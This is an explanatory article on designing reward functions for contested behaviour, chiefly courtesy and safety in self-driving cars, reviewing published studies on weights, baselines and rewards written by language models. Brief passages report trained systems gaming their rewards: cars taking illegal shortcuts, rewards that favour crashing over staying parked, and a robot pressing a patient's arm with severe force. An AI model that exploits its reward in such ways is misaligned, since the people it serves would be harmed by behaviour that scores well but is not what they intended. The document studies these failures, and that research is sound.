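# Specifying reward functions for socially and morally contested behaviour in AI systems

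## What a reward function is and what makes some behaviour hard to reward

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each step of an artificial system's behaviour. Engineers use reward functions in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. They also use them in planning, where a program compares possible courses of action before taking one. Planners usually work with a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed.

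Everything the designers want from the system therefore has to be expressed as a number. This is easy for some tasks, such as chess, where a program can get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the scoring is uncontroversial. It is harder for a self-driving car, which has to reach its destination but also merge without barging in, leave cyclists enough room when passing, and give up some of its passenger's time for the comfort of other road users. People disagree about how much time it should give up. Programs that rank patients for donor organs and the language models behind chat assistants raise similar problems, but engineers have written the most detailed formulas for driving.

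A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. One complete run, such as a single drive, is a *trajectory*, and the sum of the rewards along it is the *return*. Because chance affects every drive, one policy can produce many different trajectories, so engineers compare policies by their average return. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the reward function it optimises.

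In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved, without rewarding particular ways of achieving it. A chess program that earned points for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. This advice is sound for chess but harder to follow for driving. A rude merge and a courteous one can leave every car in the same place a minute later, but people also care how the cars got there.

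Nobody can write down a separate number for every situation a car might meet. Designers instead choose *features*, which are measured quantities such as delay, distance to another car, or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). Each feature gets a *weight*, the number that fixes how much it counts against the others, and the reward is the sum:

reward = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + w₃ × feature₃ + …

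*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most published driving rewards add their terms together. Some of these designs weight the terms explicitly, and the rest in effect give every term a weight of 1.

### Weights as exchange rates

A car on a slip road can merge onto a motorway through an early gap or a late one. Its reward function gives it 1 point for every second it saves compared with waiting at the end of the ramp for an empty road, and subtracts w points for every unit of hard braking it forces on the driver behind. (A unit might be one second of braking above a fixed threshold, but the definition does not matter here.) The early merge saves 10 seconds and forces 3 units of braking, so its return is 10 − 3w. The late merge saves 4 seconds and forces 1 unit, so its return is 4 − w.

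| w | Early merge | Late merge | The car takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | the early gap |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | the early gap |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | either |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | the late gap |

The choice changes at w = 3. Merging early saves 6 seconds but makes the driver behind brake by 2 more units, so the two merges tie when 2 units of braking count as much as 6 seconds. The weight is the number of seconds that one unit of braking counts for. A car with w = 3 will give up at most three seconds of its passenger's time to spare a stranger one unit of braking.

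The same weight w applies at every other merge. Suppose that going early at the next junction again saves 6 seconds but causes only 1 extra unit of braking. The car will then go early whenever w is below 6. A designer who sets w to 4 because the late merge looked right at the first junction has also decided, perhaps without noticing, that the car will push in at the second.

The top row of the table covers the case where the designer never thought about the driver behind. Leaving a feature out of the sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the car takes the early gap however hard the other driver has to brake. Knox and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from earlier work on AI safety, write that a missing attribute "implicitly expresses indifference" to whatever it would have measured. Such omissions recur in published work. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine publications whose driving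 rewards have no term for comfort.

With more than two features, a reward function sets more trade-offs than its designer can choose independently. Shi and Knox (2026) note in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no preference between trajectories, so only the weights' proportions matter. Ten features therefore leave nine free numbers, which fix the trade-offs for all 45 possible pairs. These trade-offs have to be consistent with one another. If a unit of braking is worth 3 seconds and a sudden swerve is worth 2 units of braking, then a swerve is worth 6 seconds, whether or not anyone would have agreed to that figure if asked directly.

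Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, train simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia. A car earns 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches on its route. With the coefficients at the top of their range, it loses 1 for crossing a red light and 0.01 for every tenth of a second in which it accelerates, brakes or corners harder than 3 metres per second squared. Crossing one red light therefore cancels out the reward for four waypoints, and carries the same penalty as ten seconds of rough driving. A collision at 36 km/h carries a penalty of 2, the same as crossing two red lights, but at this setting it also ends the run, so the car can earn no further reward. Sisask and colleagues draw most of the coefficients at random during training because different values produce different drivers, some of whom avoid collisions above all else while others largely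 ignore them. They did not intend the values as moral judgements. They also left out any penalty for crossing a stop line, because their map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs. The trained cars stop at such a line only when another vehicle is coming, and not always then.

A plain weighted sum trades one feature against another at a constant rate, so the tenth unit of braking lowers the reward as much as the first. That is probably wrong, since ten drivers who each brake a little have less to complain about than one who has to brake violently. Designers can fix this by changing the feature, for instance by squaring the braking before they multiply it by the weight. An absolute prohibition is harder to express, because in a weighted sum a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any loss. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns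 against representing a strict medical prohibition only as a large negative reward, because the optimiser may violate it in exchange for gains elsewhere.

Traffic modellers have long combined a weight on how an action affects others with a fixed prohibition. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, describe a lane-changing rule with a "politeness factor" p, which is similar to w. At p = 0 a simulated driver considers only its own acceleration, and at p = 1 the effect on its neighbours counts as much as the effect on itself. Whatever the value of p, the rule also forbids any change that would force the driver behind to brake harder than about 4 metres per second squared, a limit that someone had to choose.

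*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) applies to rewards an older doubt about whether all goods can be compared on a single scale. The mathematics behind a reward function requires a ranking, ties allowed, of every pair of outcomes, so someone who thinks that happiness and justice are not comparable cannot express that view in one. The paper concludes that engineers should know what they give up by using rewards, not that they should abandon them. A car at the end of a slip road has to do something, and an observer can always read what it does as a ranking. But picking a gap does not commit a human driver to the same trade-off for every gap, as writing a weighted sum commits its designer.

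### Hard to measure, dependent on place, or disputed

If people complain that the merging car has the wrong w, they may be objecting to quite different things, which are easy to confuse because they are all combined in the same number.

Braking is only a stand-in for what the designers cared about, the annoyance of the driver behind, which radar cannot detect. Two drivers can brake equally hard when one is barely bothered and the other is furious. Shi and Knox treat this as the normal situation, since objectives such as passenger comfort can rarely be measured directly and the designer has to find measurable substitutes. Knox and colleagues give an example from inside the car. A driver brakes later than the passenger would like, and for a moment the passenger does not know whether the driver has seen the obstacle. The stop is safe but the moment is unpleasant, and a collision count would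 not record it. They consider asking passengers for ratings, which are biased and a nuisance to collect on every ride, and tracking whether people book the same service again, but they admit that it remains unclear exactly what to measure.

Still, research can make progress on this problem. A researcher could record heart rates, horn use and ratings from several thousand drivers who had been cut off, and then predict annoyance from gap and speed much better than braking alone predicts it. The prediction would never be perfect, but it would be right or wrong depending on how annoyed the driver actually was.

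Another complaint is that a weight can be right in one place and wrong in another. In one town, drivers might take turns at the end of a slip road and expect the car behind to ease off, while in another the same move counts as pushing in. A single w will be wrong in at least one of them. Knox and colleagues expect values and driving culture to differ by region, and suggest either many reward functions or one that takes the context as an input. Abouelazm and colleagues make a similar point about types of manoeuvre, and found no published reward that adapted itself to the driving context. Here too the remedy is more data. With enough recorded merges from each town, designers can let the weight vary with location and traffic, and the car can follow the local custom. This works because people within each town agree on what the custom is.

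Learning a custom does not settle whether to follow it. According to Kesting and colleagues, drivers in dense traffic typically keep about 1.4 seconds behind the car in front, while the German road authorities recommend 1.8. Designers can use recordings of traffic to measure the typical gap as precisely as they like, but they must still decide which figure a self-driving car should use.

The remaining complaint, that someone's interests have the wrong weight, differs from the others. Suppose a car is passing a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic, and the engineers have perfect sensors and unlimited crash data, so everyone agrees on the risks. In this invented example, if the car holds its line, the risk of serious injury is 4 in a million for the cyclist and 1 in a million for the passenger. If it moves over, the risk is 2 in a million for each of them. If k is the weight of the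 passenger's risk relative to the cyclist's, the total weighted risk per million is 4 + k for holding the line and 2 + 2k for moving over. Even with the risks agreed, the car should move over if k is below 2 and hold its line if k is above 2.

Someone who counts both people equally sets k at 1 and wants the car to move over, since that lowers the total risk. Someone who thinks a car has a special duty to the person who has trusted it with their life might set k at 3 and want it to stay on course. A third person may argue that the cyclist did not bring a heavy vehicle onto the road, set k at one half, and want the car to move over even in some cases where that raises the total risk. All three agree on the facts. This is *contested behaviour* in the strict sense, meaning that informed people disagree about what is right, so no choice of weights satisfies all of them.

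More information can reduce such a dispute. Some people may object to moving over because they overestimate the danger of a head-on crash, and they could change their minds after seeing the figures. Surveys can measure how many people hold each view and how much this varies between populations. But even after mistaken beliefs are corrected and views are counted, somebody still has to decide whether the majority's k should apply to everyone, or whether cyclists should have more say in it than people who never cycle.

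Changing the units does not help much either. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every feature in money, so that the terms add up without separate weights, and were surprised by how many prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. This approach helps when the problem is that seconds, fines and injuries come in different units. But using a single figure for every life amounts to setting k = 1, which is one of the positions in dispute. Prices based on what people would pay also favour the rich, who can pay more to avoid the same risk.

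The same pattern appears in medicine. A clinic that can phone only some of its patients might give each an equal chance of a call, call those who would benefit most, or aim for equal health at the end of the year. Zhao observes that such standards lead to different policies, especially when resources are scarce, and that no universal measure of fairness settles the choice between them. A better forecast of who will benefit makes each policy easier to carry out but gives no reason to prefer one.

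A designer can write a reward function by hand, choosing its features and weights. In an example from The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, the designer of a car's reward function must decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. A program can also learn the reward from people by fitting it to records of what they do or which of two options they prefer, although Zhao cautions that this does not remove the normative choice.

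## What goes wrong when the reward is written by hand

Knox and colleagues reviewed how rewards are written in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten closely, which took a good deal of correspondence. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, the events that end a run, the length of a time step and the discount factor (a number that makes later rewards count for less). Knox and colleagues then applied eight "sanity checks" to the rewards, most of which anyone can do on paper.

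| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward favours a way of driving, not only good outcomes | 13 of 19 publications |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives the opposite way from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 functions |
| Indifference point | The reward accepts too much risk | 9 of 9 functions |
| Loopholes | A trained car earns reward by driving badly | One mild case, in a racing game |
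| Missing features | An outcome that people care about has no term | No count |
| Redundant features | Two terms count the same outcome, such as a crash penalty and a repair bill | No count |
| Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until the car drove well | 8 of 8 teams that replied |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the top four checks is flawed, and failing any of the bottom four is a warning that it may be.

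### Rewarding habits instead of results

A car that earns reward only on arrival may crash many times before it first arrives, and until then promising and hopeless attempts earn the same reward. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for behaviour that usually helps, a practice known as *reward shaping*. The reward functions in some of the 13 publications included rewards for overtaking or for keeping away from other vehicles. Others included penalties for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel.

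Each of these habits is sometimes wrong. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian is behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the trained cars stayed in the middle of the track instead of taking the fastest line, because the reward favoured the middle. A penalty for using fuel can also discourage a useful burst of acceleration, but with the right weight it will almost never outweigh a collision. Fuel is also a real expense, whereas nobody cares about a straight steering wheel for its own sake.

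Shaping can be harmless if the designer uses a method that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Knox and colleagues recommend such methods, including one that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. In their method, the designer gives every position a score, which might rise as the car nears its destination, then rewards increases in the score and penalises decreases. A car that drives a kilometre forward and a kilometre back receives reward and then loses it, so it gains nothing by going in circles. By contrast, Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a car can collect a plain bonus for distance covered while driving away from its destination.

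Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping terms from the reward its authors actually wanted the car to earn, and only two acknowledged using shaping. If a car from one of these studies drives badly, a reader has trouble telling whether it learned badly or learned what the reward encouraged.

### Crashing, parking and the accepted risk

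For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well for half its route and then crashes with one that never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information to calculate both returns, and in seven of those nine the crash scored higher.

Some published driving rewards penalise crashes very lightly compared with what they give for driving. In one paper, a car in a simulated city earns up to 5 points every tenth of a second for driving at a good speed and loses 10 points for a collision, so about a fifth of a second of good driving makes up for a crash. In the reward published with the driving simulator CARLA, a car earns 1 point for each metre of progress and loses 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage. Cars trained on such rewards still have a reason to avoid crashing, because a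 crash ends the run and they earn nothing more. But if a car can avoid a crash only by not setting off, it scores more by driving and crashing.

Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car whose path is blocked mid-trip by a stationary obstacle. If the reward includes a penalty for every second without progress, these penalties eventually add up to more than the penalty for a collision, so driving into the obstacle scores better than waiting. The researchers also found that many reward functions subtract the same amount for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed.

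A reward can rank the parked car above the crash and still accept far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues borrow a method from utility theory. They look for the probability of success, p, at which the reward function rates a risky trip exactly as high as staying parked:

return of parking = p × return of a completed trip + (1 − p) × return of a crash

A reward function's indifference point is the success rate at which driving and parking have the same expected score. Suppose a completed 10 km trip scores 100, parking scores 0 and a crash halfway scores −150. If p is the probability of completing the trip, the expected scores are equal when 100p − 150(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.6. At that rate the car completes three trips for every two crashes. It drives 30 km on the completed trips and 10 km on the failed ones, or 20 km per crash. Under this reward, any car that crashes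 less often than once every 20 km scores higher on average than a parked one.

The same calculation can also give the penalty needed for a chosen crash rate. With a crash penalty of C points and the other scores unchanged, the indifference point is C/10 + 5 kilometres per crash. Someone who wants no more than one crash in 500,000 km therefore needs a penalty of 4,999,950 points, or about 5 million, at which one crash cancels out 50,000 completed trips.

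Published rewards are far from such values. One of the two functions that score parking above crashing gives 1 point for getting through an intersection and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten successful crossings make up for one collision, ignoring a small time penalty. Knox and colleagues converted the indifference points into kilometres per crash and compared them with estimates for American drivers. None of the nine functions required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- to 17-year-old. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as such a teenager and still score as well as a parked car.

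These comparisons are rough. The figure for drunk teenagers comes from multiplying their age group's crash rate by an estimated 37, and the returns depend on assumptions about route length and speed. One of the nine rewards was for the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world standards. But even if the estimate for the strictest function were wrong by a factor of ten, that function would still allow a crash rate 200 times that of drunk teenagers.

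Designers have a practical reason to keep the penalty for crashing low. A car that has only begun to learn crashes constantly. If each crash subtracts 5 million points, driving at its current skill level scores worse on average than staying still, so the car learns to stop moving and gets no more practice.

Knox and colleagues reply that the reward should describe the task, which does not change just because the learner is a beginner. Designers can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or temporarily use a small crash penalty that rises to its true value as the driving improves. In the example above, a car that crashes once every 1,000 km earns more reward than a parked one only while the penalty is below 9,950. Designers could keep the penalty under that limit until the car crashes less often, then raise it, and repeat this until it reaches the intended 5 million. This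 is a sensible answer, but Knox and colleagues leave testing it to later research.

Both checks need something outside the reward function to compare it with. For crashes, that is easy to find, since almost everyone prefers the parked car and governments publish accident statistics. Courtesy is harder to check because there is no agreed figure for how many merges that each save ten seconds would make up for one that forces the driver behind to brake violently. The indifference formula gives a figure for any reward function that covers both kinds of merge, but there is no accepted value to compare it with.

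### Tuning until it looks right

All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues followed roughly the same steps. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features, trained a car, watched it drive, changed the weights or features, and repeated this until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues accept this practice when the designer is adjusting a temporary training aid, or when watching the car teaches the designer something about what good driving is. Otherwise, they argue, the designer is changing the problem to suit one solution, and the reward may fail in conditions nobody tested.

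Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this worry with a small computer game in which an animal lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The animal can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, in which it is not hungry. A reward function for this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

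Booth and colleagues trained animals on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by the true score that the animals achieved. They then changed the learning program's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One function did very badly at 0.99 and well at 0.8. A designer who tunes a reward by watching one learner may therefore end up with a reward that suits only that learner.

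In the same study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning designed a reward for the game in an hour-long session. The true score would have worked as a reward with every learning algorithm on offer, but 97% of the participants shaped it anyway. For 53%, the final reward did not express the task correctly when food and water were in opposite corners. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded another that did clearly better with at least one standard learning algorithm.

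The most common cause was that participants judged how good each situation was on its own and gave it a matching reward, which happened in 83% of the sessions. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Because the learning program adds up the rewards over time, the best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever. That earns 0.3 at nearly every step, whereas an animal that goes to eat will sooner or later be thirsty a long way from the water and earn negative rewards.

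Most participants were students and the study used a single toy game, so the percentages may not carry over to professional engineers. The game was also much easier than driving in one respect, because it had a true score to check a reward against. Booth and colleagues note that for many tasks such a score is itself hard to write down. Someone tuning a car's courtesy by eye has only their own impression of whether a merge looked polite.

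A more systematic check would at least record whose impression it was. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), Muslimani and colleagues propose a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviour agrees with one person's preferences, from −1 (they disagree on every comparison) to 1 (they always agree). They warn that the result can mislead if people's stated preferences do not match what they believe. When a cyclist and a commuter rank the same merges differently, the same reward can score well against one person's preferences and badly against the other's.

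### One reward for each situation

Tuning is frustrating partly because a change that fixes the car's behaviour at one junction can spoil it at another. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggested treating a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, based on the situations the designer had in mind, rather than as definitive. If the designer tested a car only on dry roads, the reward is weak evidence of how it should drive on wet ones, so the car should be cautious there.

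Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, turned this idea into a design method. The designer writes a reward for each training situation independently, and a program looks for a common reward that explains them all. For example, the merging car from the previous section takes the late gap at the first junction if the braking weight is above 3, and the early gap at the second if the weight is below 6. A designer who wants both results might write a weight of 20 for the first junction and 1 for the second. Neither weight works at both junctions, but any weight between 3 and 6 does.

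The program makes this inference from the behaviour that each written reward produces, not from the written numbers themselves. It assumes that designers make mistakes, but are more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour:

probability of writing a reward ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces)

Here β measures how reliable the designer is. For each candidate true reward, the program calculates how likely the designer would have been to write what they wrote in each situation, and multiplies these probabilities together. This gives a range of plausible rewards, each with a probability, and the robot plans with their average.

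Ratner and colleagues tested the method with people designing rewards for a grid world and for a robot arm that had to move around a person and fragile objects. The method took 51.4% less time on average than designing one reward for all the situations at once. In new situations, the resulting behaviour's shortfall from the best possible return was 69.8% smaller. The advantage was largest when each situation contained only some of the relevant features, and mostly disappeared when every situation contained all of them.

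The designer still has to think of the right situations. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses a program to search for situations that would reveal a flaw in the current reward. Some of the useful ones did not look difficult. In one, the self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other cars.

These methods help people who can recognise good behaviour but struggle to express it in numbers. In the grid-world study, Ratner and colleagues showed participants the correct path and asked for a reward that would produce it. Using these methods means assuming that one true reward underlies everything the designer writes. If two engineers want different gaps at the same junction, the formula counts their disagreement as error and returns the single reward that best explains both.

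### Rewards written by language models

Hand-chosen weights remain common in new driving systems. The physical safety reward in *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) is a weighted sum of five terms for collisions, staying on the road, progress, distance to others and comfort. Since about 2023, researchers have also used language models to design rewards by trial and error, much faster than people can. The model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. A program trains a policy on each one and reports how well the policy did, and the model then revises the best reward function.

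Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, applied the method to a racing game on which experts had already done a great deal of work. Their instruction was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and the team trained cars on five of them. A second model, which could also interpret video, compared the cars in pairs and chose the best. One of the researchers then commented on how that car drove.

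In all ten repetitions, the final car met the team's standard for clean racing, and in three of them it finished higher on average than the game's existing champion-level program. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of the ten cars met the standard. The method automated most of the writing and tuning of the reward but still depended on a person watching the cars.

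Somebody also had to decide what sportsmanship meant. Ma and colleagues measured it by the time a car spent touching other cars and the time it spent off the track. They added the second measure after some cars took illegal shortcuts. They set the limits at the worst values from five training runs of the existing program, which used a reward that experts had written by hand. Ten people who knew the game agreed with one another on only 78.5% of the comparisons between cars. The model agreed with them on 74.1%, so it was nearly as good a judge as another person.

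*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design (2026)* compares methods of this kind on simulated robots. Most of the rewards that the language models wrote were still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. Some of the resulting policies scored well but behaved terribly. A robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain. Two of the researchers also rated videos of the robots. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether a robot had done its task, but at only 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. Two raters are very few, but the difference is what one would expect if instructions usually state what to achieve and leave out most of how to do it. The paper suggests that stronger methods will widen this gap unless natural behaviour becomes part of what they optimise.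 This matters for courteous driving, because courtesy depends almost entirely on how a car does something.

Other researchers skip the code and let a model supply the reward directly. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes systems that calculate part of a car's reward from how closely the camera image matches a written description of good or bad driving. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), Anvar, Chen and colleagues asked small language models to rate each action of a simulated car from 0 to 10. Their prompt told the models to prioritise avoiding collisions, then keeping to about 30 metres per second where safe, and to favour smooth, human-like driving. The car's reward was the average of this rating and the simulator's reward.

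The experiment used two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, with the same prompt. After the longer of two training periods, the car trained with Qwen's ratings averaged about 28 metres per second on the highway and avoided collisions in 57% of its test drives. The car trained with Gemma's ratings averaged about 23 metres per second and avoided collisions in 99%. Gemma's car was slower and safer in all six comparisons that averaged the rewards in this way. The simulator exaggerates the benefit of driving slowly, because the other cars pull ahead and leave an empty road. Even so, the words "safe" and "human-like" didn't specify how to balance speed against safety, and the two models' ratings balanced them differently, without the visible weight that a handwritten reward would have had.

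Language models can also choose the weights in a formula that people write, so the result can still be inspected. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort. GPT-5 reads a passenger's instruction, such as a remark about being in a rush, and proposes the three weights, a preferred speed, and the shortest time to a possible collision that still counts as safe. The proposals must stay within preset limits, and experts then review them.

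With fixed weights, the simulated car drove much the same under aggressive and conservative instructions, but with GPT-5's weights it drove clearly differently. It then completed 67.4% of its routes successfully under aggressive instructions and 71.6% under conservative ones. Part of the difference comes from the safety threshold, which is looser for aggressive instructions, so the car leaves everyone else on the road less room when its passenger is in a hurry. GPT-5 proposed how much less, and the reviewers accepted it.

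## Courtesy as a term in the reward

Leaving other drivers' braking out of the cost function mattered less when self-driving cars simply predicted what people would do and kept out of their way. Newer planners also predict how people will react to the car, and a car that expects the driver behind to brake can cut in front. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, noticed that cars with such planners were starting to cut people off and to inch forward at junctions so as to go first. They proposed a cost function that includes the other driver's inconvenience:

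total cost = car's own cost + λ × max(0, other driver's cost − that driver's cost in the baseline)

The car's own cost covers safety, speed, comfort and progress towards its goal. The rest is the courtesy term, weighted by λ. Its baseline is an imagined alternative, such as the same road without the car.

For each possible plan, the car predicts the driver's best response and what that response would cost the driver. It subtracts the driver's baseline cost, counting a negative result as zero, then multiplies the result by λ and adds its own cost. Suppose a motorway driver with nobody in the way has a cost of 2. If the car merges through a small gap, its own cost is 1 and the driver's rises to 7, so the total is 1 + 5λ. If it waits for a larger gap, its own cost is 3 and the driver's is 4, so the total is 3 + 2λ. The car therefore waits whenever λ is above two thirds.

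In the simulations, cars with a higher λ left more room when they merged, and the human driver braked less. When the human driver was going faster, a courteous car merged behind instead of in front. At a left turn across oncoming traffic, a selfish car turned at once and made the human driver brake, while a courteous one waited in the middle of the junction. These results assume that the car has the driver's cost function, which no real car has.

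Sun and colleagues argue that without the subtraction, the car would be penalized for every cost the driver has, including costs it did not cause, and might become too cautious. They justify the max(0, …) with a finding from psychology that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. The car is therefore penalized for making the driver worse off than in the baseline but not rewarded for making them better off.

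### Who goes first depends on the baseline

Sun and colleagues tried three baselines:

- The car is absent, and the driver has the road to themselves.
- The car is fully helpful and does whatever suits the driver best.
- The car carries on as before, for instance at the same speed, and the driver adapts to it.

They considered the first baseline very generous and doubted that the second was fair, since the car may have a passenger with needs of their own. The choice of baseline makes no difference in the lane changes and left turns above, because the driver would have kept going under all three.

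The choice of baseline matters when a human driver wants to turn right and an autonomous car is approaching from the left. If the car were absent or fully helpful, the driver would turn at once. If the car carried on as before, the driver would have to slow down and let it pass. Suppose waiting lowers the driver's reward by 4, and giving way lowers the car's reward by 3.

| | Car goes first | Car gives way |
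|---|---|---|
| Car's own cost | 0 | 3 |
| Driver's cost | 4 | 0 |
| Total cost if the baseline is an absent or fully helpful car (driver's cost 0) | 4λ | 3 |
| Total cost if the baseline is a car that carries on (driver's cost 4) | 0 | 3 |

With either of the first two baselines, the car gives way once λ is above 0.75. With the third, it goes first however large λ is, because the driver was going to wait anyway and the courtesy term is zero in both columns. In the simulations, the courteous car also slowed down under the first two baselines and went first under the third.

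An engineer could therefore set the courtesy weight to a million and still get a car that never gives way at this junction. The choice of baseline determines who has a claim to the road. If the baseline is an absent car, the driver is entitled to a clear junction. If it is a car that carries on, the car is entitled to its present speed and the driver has to fit in. This third baseline may seem natural here, since on many roads the driver who is joining must give way, but it would also entitle a speeding car to keep speeding. Choosing a baseline is a moral judgement about priority, but it takes the form of a technical definition, so few engineers would think to argue about it as they would about a weight.

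The baseline has this effect only because of the max(0, …). Without it, the formula would subtract the same amount from both columns, leaving their order unchanged, and the car would give way above λ = 0.75 under every baseline. Under the fully helpful baseline, the difference is never negative, because nothing the car does can leave the driver better off than a car devoted to helping them would. The max therefore changes nothing, and the car behaves as if λ multiplied the driver's whole cost, which is the design that Sun and colleagues had set aside as too cautious.

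Researchers have met the same problem when trying to discourage unwanted side effects. Some designers penalise a system for changing its surroundings, and they need a baseline to measure the change against. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares three: the state of the world when the system started, the state if it had done nothing since then, and the state if it had done nothing in the last step only. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. They regard finding a safe baseline for such tasks as an open problem.

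Formal definitions of harm also need a default action for comparison. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) can't classify an action as harmful or harmless until someone specifies that default. For a medical treatment, the default is usually no treatment or a placebo. According to *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), the answer also depends on whose idea of a good outcome applies. When a parent refuses a child ice cream, for example, one might use the parent's idea instead of the child's. A courteous car has the same problem, because the "driver's cost" in its formula is the engineers' model of what drivers mind.

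### The drivers outside the formula

The courtesy term covers only one driver. In another simulation, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-way road, so the car has to use the oncoming lane to get past. A human driver is coming the other way, and a third vehicle is waiting behind the car. With the fully helpful baseline and a high enough λ, the car backs up to block the third vehicle until the human driver has passed, then goes round the obstacle.

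Sun and colleagues call this truly collaborative, though perhaps impractical on real roads. The occupants of the third vehicle might not find it collaborative, since the formula has no term for their inconvenience and the car can hold them up for as long as that helps the favoured driver. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that being courteous to everyone becomes difficult when many people are on the road.

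One solution is to add up the effects on everybody. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) does this for route choice in a city. Each self-driving car's reward is minus its own travel time, minus β times the total delay it causes all other vehicles. The researchers calculate this delay by running the same simulated day again without that car. For 400 cars and 10,000 days of training, this would take four million extra runs, so they also tested a version that calculates the delay only for the most influential cars, which worked about as well.

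In a simulation of Ingolstadt in which 40% of the vehicles were self-driving, selfish routing made human drivers' journeys 1.7% longer than before the self-driving cars arrived. With the extra term, the increase was 1.1%, and the self-driving cars' own journeys also became shorter. A higher β could help the human drivers further, but it could also slow down the self-driving cars and the traffic as a whole. The human drivers were still worse off than before, and whether they have a complaint again depends on the baseline. Delay is also easier to handle than courtesy, because a simulator can measure it in seconds and nearly everyone wants less of it.

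### What recorded driving can show

Sun and colleagues also asked whether people drive as if they had a courtesy term. They took 153 lane changes to the left on Interstate 80 in California from the public NGSIM recordings. They fitted two cost functions to 100 of these, one with only selfish features and one that also had the courtesy term, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers weights from behaviour and which a later section covers. They then had a simulated car perform the other 53 lane changes with each cost function.

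With the courtesy term, the simulated car followed the real drivers' paths more closely and left a larger gap for the driver behind. An extra term nearly always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, so the stronger evidence comes from the 53 lane changes that were not used for fitting. They suggest that drivers take some account of the person behind them, but they do not show why, since a driver who fears a rear-end collision has a selfish reason to leave a larger gap. Lane changes also cannot show which baseline people have in mind, because all three baselines give the same result in a lane change.

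The fitted weights are also hard to interpret. Relative to a weight of 1 for reaching the target lane, adding the courtesy term cut the weight for keeping to the speed limit from 20,800 to 196 and raised the weight for jerk from 580 to 67,000. The courtesy weight was 98,900. Because adding one feature changed two other weights by a factor of more than a hundred, none of these numbers is a reliable measure of how much drivers care about something.

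Sun and colleagues admit that the courtesy weight remains "difficult to set". They write that fitting it to recordings models human drivers, which may not be what a car should aim for. They suggest that designers might make cars more courteous than people, particularly when the cars carry no passengers. *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) replaces the weight with an "inconvenience budget", a fixed limit that the robot's plan must stay within. A limit may be easier to explain to the public than a weight.

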